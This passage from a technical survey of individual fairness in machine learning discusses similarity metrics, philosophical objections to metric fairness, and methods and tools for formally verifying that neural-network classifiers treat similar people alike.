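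Zuo and Khalili also use random thresholds, and show that fairness holds if the threshold is spread widely enough. For example, if it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 50-point range of credit scores, one extra point changes an applicant's chance of approval by at most two percentage points. They then use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution that is spread widely enough. Their method needs a continuous range of thresholds. Wu and colleagues prove that if the classifier is drawn at random from a finite list of N yes/no classifiers, at least one of them not constant, the fairness inequality needs an extra allowance of at least 1/N, which is one percentage point for 100 thresholds. They also mention a drawback: if each application gets a new random draw, the same person can apply twice and get different answers.

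Another way to avoid the chain is to set the tolerance below the smallest step of a feature. If the bank records incomes in whole thousands and tolerates differences of $500, no two distinct incomes count as similar and the chain can't start. But the definition then compares only people with equal recorded incomes, so the tolerance has no effect. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) similarly notes that every model has some effective Lipschitz constant on a finite dataset. For the $50,000 threshold and incomes in whole dollars, this constant is 1 per dollar, which allows opposite decisions for people one dollar apart.

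Local guarantees avoid the chain by leaving people near the boundary, for whom small differences matter most, without a certificate. With the $50,000 threshold and a tolerance of $1,000, everyone below $49,000 and everyone from $51,000 upwards can have one. Nobody in between can, because a difference of $1,000 or less would put them on the other side of the threshold. If 4% of applicants are in this band, the certified rate can't exceed 96%, however good the verifier is.

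### Where similarity definitions come from

Dwork and colleagues left the metric for others to supply. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), by Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, gives the example of experts judging that a student with a certain grade average at one university is similar to a student with a different average at another. It reports that little progress had been made in getting numerical similarity judgments from people. Part of the difficulty, according to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), is that agreeing on a metric seems to require solving a hard fairness problem first.

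Logical rules, such as "ages within five years and everything else equal", are much easier to write down. They also suit verifiers, because a solver can take them directly as constraints. But their limits are somewhat arbitrary. A five-year rule counts people aged 40 and 45 as similar but puts no direct requirement on people aged 40 and 46.

Several groups have tried to learn the metric from human judgements. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) assumes an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers a limited number of questions about a sample of people, such as which of two applicants a third more closely resembles. The method builds an approximate metric from the answers and, under certain assumptions, extends it to people outside the sample.

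Other methods use different kinds of evidence:

- *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) learns from absolute ratings of individual cases. People find comparisons easier to make, but absolute judgements are often easier to obtain because institutions already have records of them.
- *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), by Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, learns from examples that deserve similar treatment, including groups of similar cases that people picked by hand. Training with the learned metrics improved fairness on tasks prone to gender and racial bias.
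- *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes an approach by Gillen and colleagues in which a regulator never defines similarity but recognises unfair decisions on sight, and the system learns from these objections.

A certificate that uses a learned metric applies to that metric, which is only an estimate of the arbiter's. Suppose the learned distance exceeds the arbiter's by at most η. A proof that the output gap is within the learned distance then guarantees only that the gap is within the arbiter's distance plus η. If the bound η holds with 95% confidence, the combined guarantee holds with at most 95% confidence, even if the verifier uses no sampling.

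Causal definitions compare a person with a counterfactual version of the same person, changing the recorded race and anything race would have influenced, such as the postcode. The hiring example by Akash and colleagues similarly adjusted college rank along with ethnicity. If each person has just one counterpart for each value of the attribute, and these people are all counterparts of one another, the chains stay short and a yes/no classifier can satisfy the definition without giving everyone the same answer. However, the definition depends on a causal model of how race affects postcode, and if that model is wrong, even a correct proof applies to the wrong pairs of people.

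### Working backwards from the model

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, reverse the usual order by starting from a finished model and looking for the smallest metric under which it is individually fair. They argue that people may find it easier to judge a metric than to invent one. They call a metric minimal within a family if the model is fair under it and under no other metric in the family that is at least as strict for every pair of individuals.

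Without a restriction on the family, the answer is correct but useless. The minimal metric sets the distance between two people equal to the gap between their outputs:

D_X(x, x′) = D_Y(h(x), h(x′)).

Every model is fair under this metric, and anyone who wants to understand it has to understand the whole model. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore restrict the search to weighted Lᵖ metrics, which give each feature a fixed weight. For a linear model with coefficients β₁, …, β_d, they prove that there is exactly one minimal metric in this family:

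D_X(x, x′) = |β₁| · |x₁ − x₁′| + … + |β_d| · |x_d − x_d′|.

The minimal metric weights each feature by the absolute value of its coefficient. For example, a credit score might be 0.2, plus 0.004 for every $1,000 of income, plus 0.01 for every year in the current job, minus 0.06 for women. Its minimal metric has weights of 0.004, 0.01 and 0.06. The model is fair under this metric because the gap between two scores is the sum of three differences that may partly cancel, while the metric adds their absolute values. No smaller weights would work, because for some pairs nothing cancels. A man with $10,000 more income and two more years in his job than a woman scores 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.12 higher, which is exactly their distance.

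A regulator can discuss the weights in concrete terms. In this model, a difference in gender counts as much as $15,000 of income, which few people would defend. The method is less informative about proxies. If the bank replaces gender with a correlated feature, the weight on gender drops to zero, and the regulator has to notice that the new feature is a proxy for gender. The minimal metric is hard to compute for neural networks, so Yeom and Fredrikson choose a metric and use randomised smoothing to make the network satisfy it.

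### Does similar treatment make a classifier fair?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't serve as the definition of fairness, since a university that rejects every applicant satisfies it. A tool that predicts reoffending and satisfies metric fairness will also still satisfy it if its developers add the same large amount to everyone's risk score, because the differences between scores stay the same, even though everyone looks more dangerous for no reason.

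These two examples harm everybody, but Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows that a developer can also target a group. The developer starts with a model whose scores satisfy metric fairness and "folds" them. Scores below 0.5 stay the same, a score s between 0.5 and 0.7 becomes 1 − s, and scores above 0.7 drop by 0.4. No two scores end up further apart than before, so any certificate of metric fairness for the old scores is also valid for the new ones. But if the cutoff is 0.45, the model now approves people who originally scored 0.5 or 0.9 and refuses those who scored between 0.55 and 0.85. A developer who knows that most members of an ethnic group score in that range can exclude them this way. Räz notes that also requiring the scores to keep their order would prevent some such manipulations.

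One reply to Fleisher is that these cases violate justice or some other value, but not fairness in the narrow sense. Fleisher answers that a capable student whom the university rejects along with everyone else could aptly call the rejection unfair. This disagreement matters little for certification, because a proof of similar treatment rules out one kind of wrong either way. The proof is misleading only if the bank presents it as proof that its classifier is fair in every respect.

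The definition of similarity can itself encode bias. Averaging many arbiters' judgements removes most random errors but not shared biases, and Fleisher points to psychological evidence that people share systematic biases they are unaware of. A classifier could then have a valid individual-fairness certificate and still treat people as unequally as the arbiters did. Ilvento assumes an arbiter without explicit biases, which doesn't rule out biases the arbiter is unaware of. Fleisher proposes checking group statistics as well, since a bias that is invisible in single comparisons may show up in the totals. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, also argues that the two approaches are not fundamentally in conflict.

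Fleisher's third objection is that nobody can build a metric without first deciding which differences are fair to consider. A university that prefers white applicants because they do better in a racist job market can satisfy individual fairness under a metric that counts race as a relevant difference. In Räz's extreme case, the data identify each person uniquely and the metric puts any two people at distance 1, so any classifier whose outputs differ by at most 1 is individually fair. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) likewise calls individual fairness circular as a definition of fairness.

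Fleisher finds promising the reply that a metric is still a useful way to collect moral judgements and apply them consistently. The same reply seems to be the right defence of certificates. People decide what counts as similar, and the proof shows whether a classifier is consistent with their decision across millions of cases, too many to review by hand.

Eva doubts that decision can be made in a principled way. If a second algorithm selects the features that matter for similarity, someone has to check whether that algorithm is fair, and using individual fairness for the check leads to a regress. Equally accurate algorithms may also produce very different metrics. Eva prefers a group criterion that needs no metric for individuals. This criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to match the difference between their actual base rates. But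 Eva acknowledges that swapping the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified member of the same group leaves the average unchanged. Eva would use other group criteria to detect large numbers of such swaps, but this does little to protect an individual whose score is swapped.

Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then gains 20 points on the SAT. The committee prefers the new Claire to the old one but still can't choose between her and Bridget. If being undecided means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, then both versions of Claire are as far from the ideal as Bridget is. But the new Claire is also closer to the ideal than the old one, which is a contradiction.

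This argument looks weaker than the others. Metric fairness needs only an upper limit on how differently the university may treat two people. The limit could be 0.05 between Bridget and either version of Claire, and 0.01 between the two versions, without ranking anyone. Choosing 0.05 would take another moral judgement.

### Who has a complaint, and how similar is similar enough?

Ben-David and colleagues propose that a fairness notion is individual only if a bounded number of people is always enough to prove a violation. Metric fairness meets this test because two similar people treated too differently prove a violation, however everyone else is treated. Requiring equal approval rates across groups does not, because decisions about other people could restore the balance. The distributional guarantee of Wicker and colleagues also fails the test, since one pair with a large gap doesn't show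 that the average gap is too large.

They also want a definition to identify who was mistreated. The inequality of Dwork and colleagues is symmetric, so it shows that two similar people got different decisions but not which of them has a complaint. Ranking approval above refusal solves this for loans. Some definitions are directional, such as the rule that a less qualified person must never do better than a more qualified one. A fixed income threshold satisfies this rule if income is the measure of qualification, because the bank never approves a poorer applicant while refusing a richer one. The rule therefore avoids the chain, but it requires ranking people by merit. Fleisher objects that oppression affects how merit is distributed in society, so such a ranking is likely to reproduce that oppression.

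Even with an agreed metric, the result depends on the tolerance, which many papers leave unspecified or derive from the model under test. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can distort comparisons. It studies models that perform several tasks at once, such as predicting a patient's risk of death and length of stay, and measures how far the gaps between the tasks' scores exceed a tolerance. Suppose each model's tolerance is derived from distances inside that model. Model A has a typical gap of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.10, while model B has a gap of 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.20. A exceeds its tolerance by 0.10 and B by only 0.05, so B looks fairer. With a shared tolerance of 0.10, A still exceeds it by 0.10 but B exceeds it by 0.15, so A looks fairer.

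Ding and colleagues recommend choosing one tolerance from reference data and keeping it fixed for all models. When they did this on clinical data, some methods designed only to balance the tasks had less bias than their own fairness method. Certified rates should also be compared at the same tolerance, because a model can easily get a higher rate at $100 than a better model gets at $1,000.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, score each person instead of comparing pairs. They measure how far a person's prediction is from the average prediction for people within a distance τ, giving closer people more weight. If all pairs within τ satisfy metric fairness with constant c, this difference is at most cτ. The converse fails because deviations in opposite directions cancel out. Someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours at 0.3 and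 0.7 gets a perfect score, although each neighbour's prediction differs from theirs by 0.2.

The score is useful for finding people whose predictions look out of place, but it is hard to turn into a guarantee. If τ is small, some people have no neighbours and automatically get a perfect score, so Zhao and Ng separately report how many people have at least one neighbour. If τ is large, the neighbours may not be meaningfully similar. A certificate would also have to specify the comparison group, because adding or removing other people can change someone's score even if the model and its predictions stay the same.

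## Can a trained network be checked for every possible person?

A bank that wants a global guarantee for a network it has already trained must rule out discriminatory pairs among all the people the network could classify. Verifiers do this with two copies of the network, which receive the same permitted features, such as income and savings, but different values of the protected attribute. The verifier then searches for an input on which the copies give different decisions. If it proves that none exists, the network satisfies attribute-swap fairness over the whole domain. A relaxed definition also tolerates a small difference in income, so the verifier lets the two copies receive different incomes within a set limit.

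Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that the technique comes from work on ordinary software. Programmers call it self-composition. For example, to check that a program doesn't leak secret data, they compare two runs that differ only in that data. Checking fairness also requires comparing two runs, since a refusal is evidence of unfairness only if someone similar was approved.

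### Bound propagation on a small network

Ma and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two ReLU units, small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = b − 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂

Let x₁ be a protected attribute between 0 and 8, and let x₂ be a permitted feature between −1 and 1. Suppose the bank approves a loan when y is at least 0. In the original example, b = 1. Someone with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0 then has h₁ = h₂ = 4 and y = 0.2, so the bank approves the loan. With x₁ = 8 and the same x₂, y is −0.6 and the bank refuses. This pair is a counterexample to fairness, and checking it takes two runs of the network.

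If b = 2, the lowest possible y is 0.4, so the bank approves everyone in the domain and no discriminatory pair exists. A verifier can try to prove this without testing every input by using bound propagation. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its input's range and each negative weight by the upper end, then adds the results. For the upper bound, it does the reverse. This puts x₁ + 6x₂ between −6 and 14, and x₁ − 6x₂ in the same range. After the ReLU step, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 14, so y lies between 2 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −0.8 and 2. That range includes refusals, so the verifier returns "undecided".

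The value −0.8 would require both h₁ and h₂ to be 14, which is impossible because h₁ reaches 14 only at x₂ = 1 and h₂ only at x₂ = −1. Cutting the range of x₂ into four equal slices removes most of this error. When x₂ is between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 11 and h₂ at most 8, so y is at least 2 − 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.1. When x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at most 14 and h₂ at most 5, so y is again at least 0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for the two negative slices. So y is at least 0.1 everywhere, which certifies the network.

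Slices of width w give a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.6w. Two slices would not have been enough, because they give a bound of −0.2, and more slices bring the bound closer to the true minimum. The choice of which feature to cut also matters. Cutting x₁ into a thousand slices would leave the bound at −0.8, because both units could still appear to reach 14 in the top slice.

Symbolic bounds can avoid the cuts altogether. Instead of keeping only numbers, the verifier keeps each unit's formula and replaces the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For an input z between −6 and 14, that line is 0.7(z + 6). Adding the lines for the two units gives

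h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂ + 6) + 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂ + 6) = 1.4x₁ + 8.4.

The terms in x₂ cancel. Since x₁ is at most 8, the sum is at most 19.6 and y is at least 0.04, just enough for a proof.

An exact method checks each combination of the ReLU units' on and off states separately. If both units are on, y = 2 − 0.2x₁, which is at least 0.4. If only one is on, y is at least 0.8, and both can be off only at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where y = 2. Together, these four cases give the true minimum. Two kinds of general-purpose solver automate this reasoning. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver represents each unit's state by a 0-or-1 variable and finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity such as y.

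### Searching for a discriminatory pair

For a linear classifier, the global check is easy. If the score is a weighted sum of the features and being a man adds 0.06 to it, the classifier is unfair exactly when some possible woman is rejected but would be approved with 0.06 added to her score. In 2020, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha published a verifier for linear classifiers and for kernel classifiers (such as support vector machines). Khedr and Shoukry describe the verifier as sound but incomplete, and it doesn't apply to neural networks.

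Urban and colleagues addressed neural networks the same year with Libra, a tool that divides up the input space and analyses the network forwards and backwards to find regions where the protected attribute can affect the outcome. According to Biswas and Rajan, Libra can't handle relaxed definitions of similarity and doesn't return an example when it finds a violation. Kim and colleagues report that Libra takes several hours to analyse a network with 20 hidden units, even on several processors.

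Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's tool, encodes two copies of the network for the SMT solver Z3. The networks end in a sigmoid, a curve that turns y into a score between 0 and 1. Fairify leaves out the sigmoid because two decisions differ exactly when their values of y have opposite signs. Even so, when Biswas and Rajan gave Z3 up to 30 hours for each of 25 unmodified networks, it reached an answer for only one.

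Fairify therefore divides the domain into regions (16,000 for the Census data) and shrinks the network separately for each. Bound propagation often shows that a unit's input is never positive within a region. Such a unit outputs zero for everyone there, so Fairify can delete it without changing any decision. In one Census region this removed 86% of the network. The solver then took 21 seconds to find two 89-year-olds, each working 59 hours a week, who differed only in race and got different predictions.

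If the solver can't settle a region within 100 seconds, Fairify also deletes units that stayed off in 1,000 simulated cases and look unlikely to switch on. A proof about this smaller network doesn't necessarily hold for the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the smaller network instead, and they measured no loss of accuracy. The bank would then run different networks for different regions of applicants.

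The relaxed definitions restrict where Fairify can split the inputs into regions. If people whose ages differ by up to five years count as similar, a split at age 40 could put a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old in different regions, and the check would miss that pair. Fairify therefore doesn't split the range of a relaxed feature, which makes each region harder to check.

The 25 networks have between 9 and 300 hidden units, and 16 of them come from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work. The 19 refutations and 6 undecided verdicts mentioned earlier came from 30-minute runs. Biswas and Rajan then reran the six undecided networks for an hour each, using smaller regions, and refuted three more.

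A verdict on a whole network doesn't show the large differences between regions. In a German Credit network with ten hidden units, Fairify proved 199 of 201 regions fair and found violations in the other two, so the network is unfair. The tool failed on a Census network with 200 hidden units, where it got through 8 of the 16,000 regions in half an hour without proving any of them fair or finding a violation.

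Khedr and Shoukry's tool, CertiFair, also joins two copies of the network but passes them to PeregriNN, an existing neural-network verifier. PeregriNN starts from straight-line bounds like the ones above and refines them until it finds a violation or proves that none exists. Each feature has its own tolerance, so CertiFair can check both attribute swaps (a tolerance of zero for every permitted feature) and relaxed definitions.

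CertiFair divides the domain by the combinations of categorical features, and Khedr and Shoukry report the share of these regions that contain no violation. They tested ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 20 units each, or 30 for German Credit. Under attribute swaps, 1.77% of regions were fair for Census, 14.81% for German Credit, 34.16% for Law School and 47.22% for Compas. Adding a fairness penalty during training raised all four percentages. Each region counts equally, whether it describes thousands of people or none, so the percentages are not shares of people.

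Another experiment compared local and global checks on Census networks trained to be fair around the training data. With all features scaled from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.03, the verifier found no violations near any training example, but only 65.98% of regions in the input domain were free of violations. For a network checked with a tolerance of 0.05, it found no violations near 81.42% of training examples, and 6.40% of regions were free of them. The violations were in parts of the domain far from the training data. Whether they matter depends on whether the network will ever be used to classify people with those features.

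### Bounding the largest gap in scores

Benussi and colleagues use two copies of the network to compute the largest score gap |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all pairs of inputs within a distance ε of each other, then compare that gap with the tolerance δ.

Benussi and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A MILP can represent ReLU units exactly, but not the final sigmoid. The verifier can't leave the sigmoid out here, because its shape affects the size of the gap between scores. They therefore bound the curve with straight segments above and below it. With 32 grid points, the error is around 0.00001. They also replace curved similarity regions with slightly larger ones that have flat sides. Both steps can make the computed gap too large but never too small, so the certificate remains sound.

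A MILP solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the largest gap and gradually brings them together. The upper bound is valid even if the solver is stopped early. For example, an upper bound of 0.08 after three minutes proves fairness with a tolerance of 0.08, even if the true largest gap is 0.05. A search for a discriminatory pair gives no such guarantee if it runs out of time.

Most of the networks in the experiments had one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 units, and the solver was limited to 180 seconds for each. The training data left out sensitive features, such as race. At ε = 0.25, the computed gap was above 0.5 for every network. This gap is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that any two people this similar get scores more than 0.5 apart. If they did, their scores, which range from 0 to 1, would fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold. Benussi and colleagues nevertheless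 conclude that people this similar can get opposite decisions. The result does show that leaving out the protected attribute, which guarantees fairness under attribute swaps, didn't give these networks a useful certificate under a broader metric.

Benussi and colleagues also tried networks with two hidden layers of up to 2,048 units, on a task that predicts a community's rate of violent crime. The solver still produced informative bounds within three minutes, but the bounds grew with the size of the network, probably because the solver had less time to tighten them rather than because bigger networks are less fair. Among the smaller networks, those with more layers tended to have smaller gaps.

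### Measuring how much of the domain is fair

A network with one discriminatory pair fails a yes/no check just as a network with millions does. Kim and colleagues built FairQuant to measure the difference. It computes symbolic bounds separately for the two copies, for example one for women and one for men. If both ranges of y are entirely above zero or both are entirely below it, every pair in the region is treated fairly. If one range is entirely above zero and the other entirely below it, every pair is treated unfairly.

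If x₁ takes only the values 0 and 8, two passes through the small network with b = 1 are enough to prove that it discriminates across the entire domain. In the copy with x₁ = 8, both units are on for every x₂, so the x₂ terms cancel and y is exactly −0.6. In the copy with x₁ = 0, symbolic bounds show that y is at least 0.4. Everyone with x₁ = 0 therefore gets a loan and everyone with x₁ = 8 is refused.

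When a range includes zero, FairQuant splits the region in two and tries again. It splits on the feature it estimates has the most influence, which it calculates by multiplying the width of the feature's range by the steepest effect the feature can have on the output. In the toy hiring network with 30 pairs of applicants, the initial ranges are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, so FairQuant can't certify any pairs yet. It then separates applicants with interview scores of 4 or 5 from the rest. Both ranges for these high scorers are above zero, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Separating those with a score of 3 certifies another 20%.

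Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on Fairify's 25 networks and seven new ones for Compas. For six of these 32 networks, the table shows the share of the domain that each tool proved fair and the time it took.

| Network | Features | Hidden units | Fairify | FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, BM-4 | 16 | 300 | 3.72%, 35 min | 87.03%, 71 s |
| German Credit, GC-3 | 20 | 9 | 2.98%, 8 min | 58.44%, 7 s |
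| German Credit, GC-4 | 20 | 10 | 99.00%, 4 min | 99.65%, 0.3 s |
| Census, AC-12 | 13 | 45 | 0.02%, 30 min | 70.82%, 0.9 s |
| Census, AC-5 | 13 | 128 | 0%, 33 min | 19.12%, 4 min |
| Compas, compas-7 | 6 | 10,000 | 0%, out of memory | 97.59%, 101 s |

FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks and never took more than about eight minutes. So all 25 networks in Fairify's collection are unfair, including those that Biswas and Rajan left undecided, although the two studies used partly different protected attributes. Kim and colleagues used age for German Credit and gender for Census, while Biswas and Rajan's main results use sex and race.

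The two German Credit networks with the largest certified shares, GC-4 and GC-5 (99.80%), are 70.67% and 69.33% accurate. About 70% of the people in that dataset belong to one class, so a network that always predicted that class would do equally well. These two networks probably give nearly everyone the same answer, which makes them easy to certify. The three more accurate German Credit networks have certified shares between 33% and 58%.

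The result for 10,000 hidden units also looks less impressive because the Compas domain appears to be very small. In all seven Compas networks, FairQuant proved 0.16% of the domain unfair, or one part in 625, for each violation it found. This suggests that the domain contains only 625 distinct pairs, in which case a simple loop could have tested them all. FairQuant's results for Bank and Census are better evidence of what it can do, because those domains are far too large to test this way.

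FairQuant also calculates its percentages as if every combination of features were equally likely, so they are shares of the possible combinations, not of the bank's applicants. Kim and colleagues note that the method could instead weight each region by its share of a realistic population.

Computing the two ranges separately can also prevent FairQuant from fully certifying a fair network. If a network ignores gender and decides on income alone, the two copies always agree, but both ranges of y include zero in any region that contains the income threshold. However often FairQuant halves such a region, one of the halves still contains the threshold, so a small part of the domain stays undecided unless income comes in whole steps. A solver that handles both copies together avoids this problem because it can use the constraint that both have the same income.

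### Guarantees for confident predictions only

Under relaxed definitions, chains of similar people can force a fair yes/no classifier to give everyone the same answer. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by restricting the guarantee to confident predictions. A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. If its confidence for a person x is above a threshold κ, every similar person x′ must get the same class. The decision can still change along a chain, as long as the network's confidence is at most κ near the point where it changes.

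Restricting the guarantee to high-confidence predictions is convenient because the bank can check each prediction's confidence to see whether the guarantee applies. But, like local guarantees, the restricted guarantee leaves out applicants near the decision boundary.

Checking the property involves the softmax function, which converts a network's raw outputs into probabilities. Verifiers at the time did not support softmax, so Athavale and colleagues approximate it with 35 straight segments and prove how large the resulting error can be. They then give two copies of the network to Marabou, a verifier that treats ReLU units exactly. Their networks have up to 50 units.

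For German Credit, Marabou proved fairness for gender and age at κ = 0.5, in 10 and 11 seconds. With two classes, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so this is close to an unrestricted global certificate for an ordinarily trained network. The approximation raises the threshold to at most 0.51. As with GC-4 and GC-5, the network's accuracy (71%) is hardly better than it would be if the network always gave the same answer. The same paper's robustness tests found pairs of inputs that the network classifies differently, so its output isn't constant.

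The Compas network did worse. With gender as the protected attribute, Marabou found violations at every confidence level. With ethnicity, it found a violation at κ = 0.99 in 26 seconds, and at κ = 0.999 it proved that none exist, which took 2 hours and 51 minutes, about 400 times as long. A guarantee limited to predictions made with at least 99.9% confidence may cover few real defendants.

Changing the type of network can make the proof easier. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies a similar confidence-based definition of fairness to networks made of logic gates instead of weighted sums. Once the inputs are rounded and encoded as zeros and ones, the two-copy question becomes a purely logical problem that mature SAT solvers can handle.

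### Why the cost grows

Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so an exact solver may have to consider 2ⁿ combinations for n units. A network with 20 hidden units has about a million combinations, and two copies of it, with 40 units in total, have about a trillion. In practice a solver can skip most of them, because it can use bounds to prove that many units are always on or always off within a region of inputs.

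The number of units in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard the network is to check. Fairify removed on average 91% of the Bank network with 300 hidden units, but only 11% of a Census network with 40 hidden units in four layers. It found a violation in the Bank network within half an hour, but settled no region of the Census network in an hour. Fairify computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer, so errors can build up in deep networks until few units have a definite state.

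Adding features causes a different kind of growth, because each feature multiplies the number of regions to check. In the small network, four slices of one feature were enough. Cutting every permitted feature into four slices produces about 17 million regions for Census, which has 12 such features, and about 275 billion for German Credit, which has 19. FairQuant stops after at most 20 halvings, which is fewer than two per permitted feature for Census and about one for German Credit. This helps explain why it left 81% of the domain undecided for one Census network and 67% for one German Credit network. Kim and colleagues say that deeper refinement would improve the results, but each further halving can double the number of regions.

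Simple bounds are also less tight in global checks than in local ones, where the inputs vary little around a single person and most units keep their state. Zhang and Sun say global fairness is harder to verify because the check must cover the entire input space. As a result, according to Benussi and colleagues, approximations made for one person's neighbourhood aren't valid in a global proof.

### What general-purpose verifiers can add

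Most research on neural-network verification is about robustness and other safety properties, and its tools have become much more powerful than those built for fairness. An annual competition compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which computes symbolic bounds on graphics processors and splits both input ranges and the states of units. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

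The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. This doesn't show that global fairness can be proved for a network of that size. Its problems each start from one given photograph and change some or all of the pixels, whereas a global fairness proof has to let every feature take any value in its domain. None of the competition's 25 sets of problems is about fairness.

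The methods carry over better. Biswas and Rajan found in 2022 that the verifiers they tried accepted only one network input, which excluded questions about pairs of people. Merging two copies of the network into one solves this. For attribute swaps, the merged network needs one set of permitted features and two values of the protected attribute. For relaxed definitions, it can take a person's income and a difference d as inputs, and give the second copy the income plus d. The similarity rule then becomes a range for d, the kind of condition these tools handle best.

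Kim and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN on a merged network, and it found violations within seconds. They object that it stops at the first violation and doesn't measure how much of the domain is fair. This seems fixable, since a user could run it separately on each region, as Fairify and CertiFair do with their own solvers. It is harder to tell how many regions it could prove fair, which Kim and colleagues don't report.

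The competition already includes some problems that involve comparing two inputs, as a fairness check does. One set involves checking whether a larger input always leads to a larger output in networks that help run databases and video streaming.

Clip-and-Verify, a new technique in α,β-CROWN, also looks promising for fairness. It discards parts of a region where no violation is possible and tightens the bounds on the rest. The developers say it can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half in proofs that a control system is stable. These proofs are closer to global fairness proofs than image robustness proofs are, because they cover a whole region of possible states rather than the surroundings of one input. But halving the running time offsets only about one extra cut, and the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of features.

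Some of these tools can give answers that are not proofs. SobolBox, which came seventh, tests carefully spread sample points, and its developer describes its "no violation" verdict as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, which came fifth, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An auditor who uses a general verifier for a fairness certificate therefore has to check whether the result is a proof.

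So far, fairness research has used the new tools mainly for local proofs. The repair method of Ma and colleagues (2026) uses auto-LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, to bound a network's internal values over one person's similarity set. Inputs in that set vary much less than in a global check, and only one copy of the network is needed.

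## Can the guarantee cover particular people or a population instead of everyone?

A bank can prove fairness for particular applicants, or bound the average unfairness in a population, instead of proving fairness for everyone. Both options take much less computation than a global proof, but they leave some people without protection.

### Certifying one person in two steps

LCIFR, the method of Ruoss and colleagues, divides the work among three parties. A regulator writes the similarity rule, for example that race doesn't matter and numerical features may differ by up to α. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's description into a list of numbers (a representation). The producer aims to give similar people nearly the same representation. A data consumer, such as a bank, then trains a classifier on the representations without needing to know the similarity rule.

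To train the encoder, the producer searches for people who are similar to x under the rule but whose representations differ from x's by more than a tolerance in at least one coordinate. The training loss penalises the excess and includes a second term that keeps the representations useful for prediction. Because the search can miss violations, training alone does not establish the guarantee, which must be proved afterwards for each person separately.

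In the first step, the producer computes how far any similar person's representation can be from that of x:

ε = max |f_j(x) − f_j(x′)|, over every x′ in S(x) and every coordinate j.

A MILP can represent both the similarity rule and the ReLU encoder exactly, so ε is exact. The encoder therefore maps everyone similar to x into a box that extends ε in each direction from f(x). In the second step, the consumer uses another MILP to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in this box the same label. If both steps succeed, everyone in S(x) gets the same decision as x.

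The method is conservative because the box also contains points that don't correspond to any similar person. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, and the bank approves anyone whose coordinates add up to at least 0. An applicant is at (0.3, 0.3), and the people similar to her lie on a line from (−0.1, 0.7) to (0.7, −0.1). All of them have a sum of 0.6, so the bank approves them all. But the box extends ε = 0.4 from her in each coordinate, so it has a corner at (−0.1, −0.1), where the sum is −0.2. The second step therefore fails, and the applicant gets no certificate even though the bank treats her fairly. A solver that handled the encoder and the classifier together could avoid this, but then the two parties would have to share their models.

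The table shows results for a demanding rule that lets the listed attributes change freely and every numerical feature differ by 0.3 standard deviations (about four years of age in the Census data). The encoders had at most one hidden layer of 20 units, and the classifier was a logistic regression. Each pair of percentages compares ordinary training with LCIFR.

| Dataset | Test cases | Attributes that may change | Accuracy | Certified rate |
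|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 15,060 | gender | 83.3 → 81.3 | 47.5 → 97.6 |
| Compas | 1,056 | race | 65.6 → 63.7 | 30.9 → 75.6 |
| Crime (communities) | 399 | state | 84.4 → 81.5 | 6.2 → 63.3 |
| German Credit | 200 | gender | 76.0 → 70.0 | 68.0 → 95.5 |
| Health | 43,683 | gender, age | 80.7 → 80.7 | 24.7 → 97.3 |
| Law School | 17,205 | race, gender | 84.4 → 84.5 | 11.6 → 28.9 |

The largest gain, 72.6 percentage points, is on Health, with no loss of accuracy. The German Credit result is much less impressive, because a classifier that always predicts the same class would be more accurate than LCIFR, which reaches 70.0%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, would also be higher, at 50% compared with LCIFR's 49.8%.

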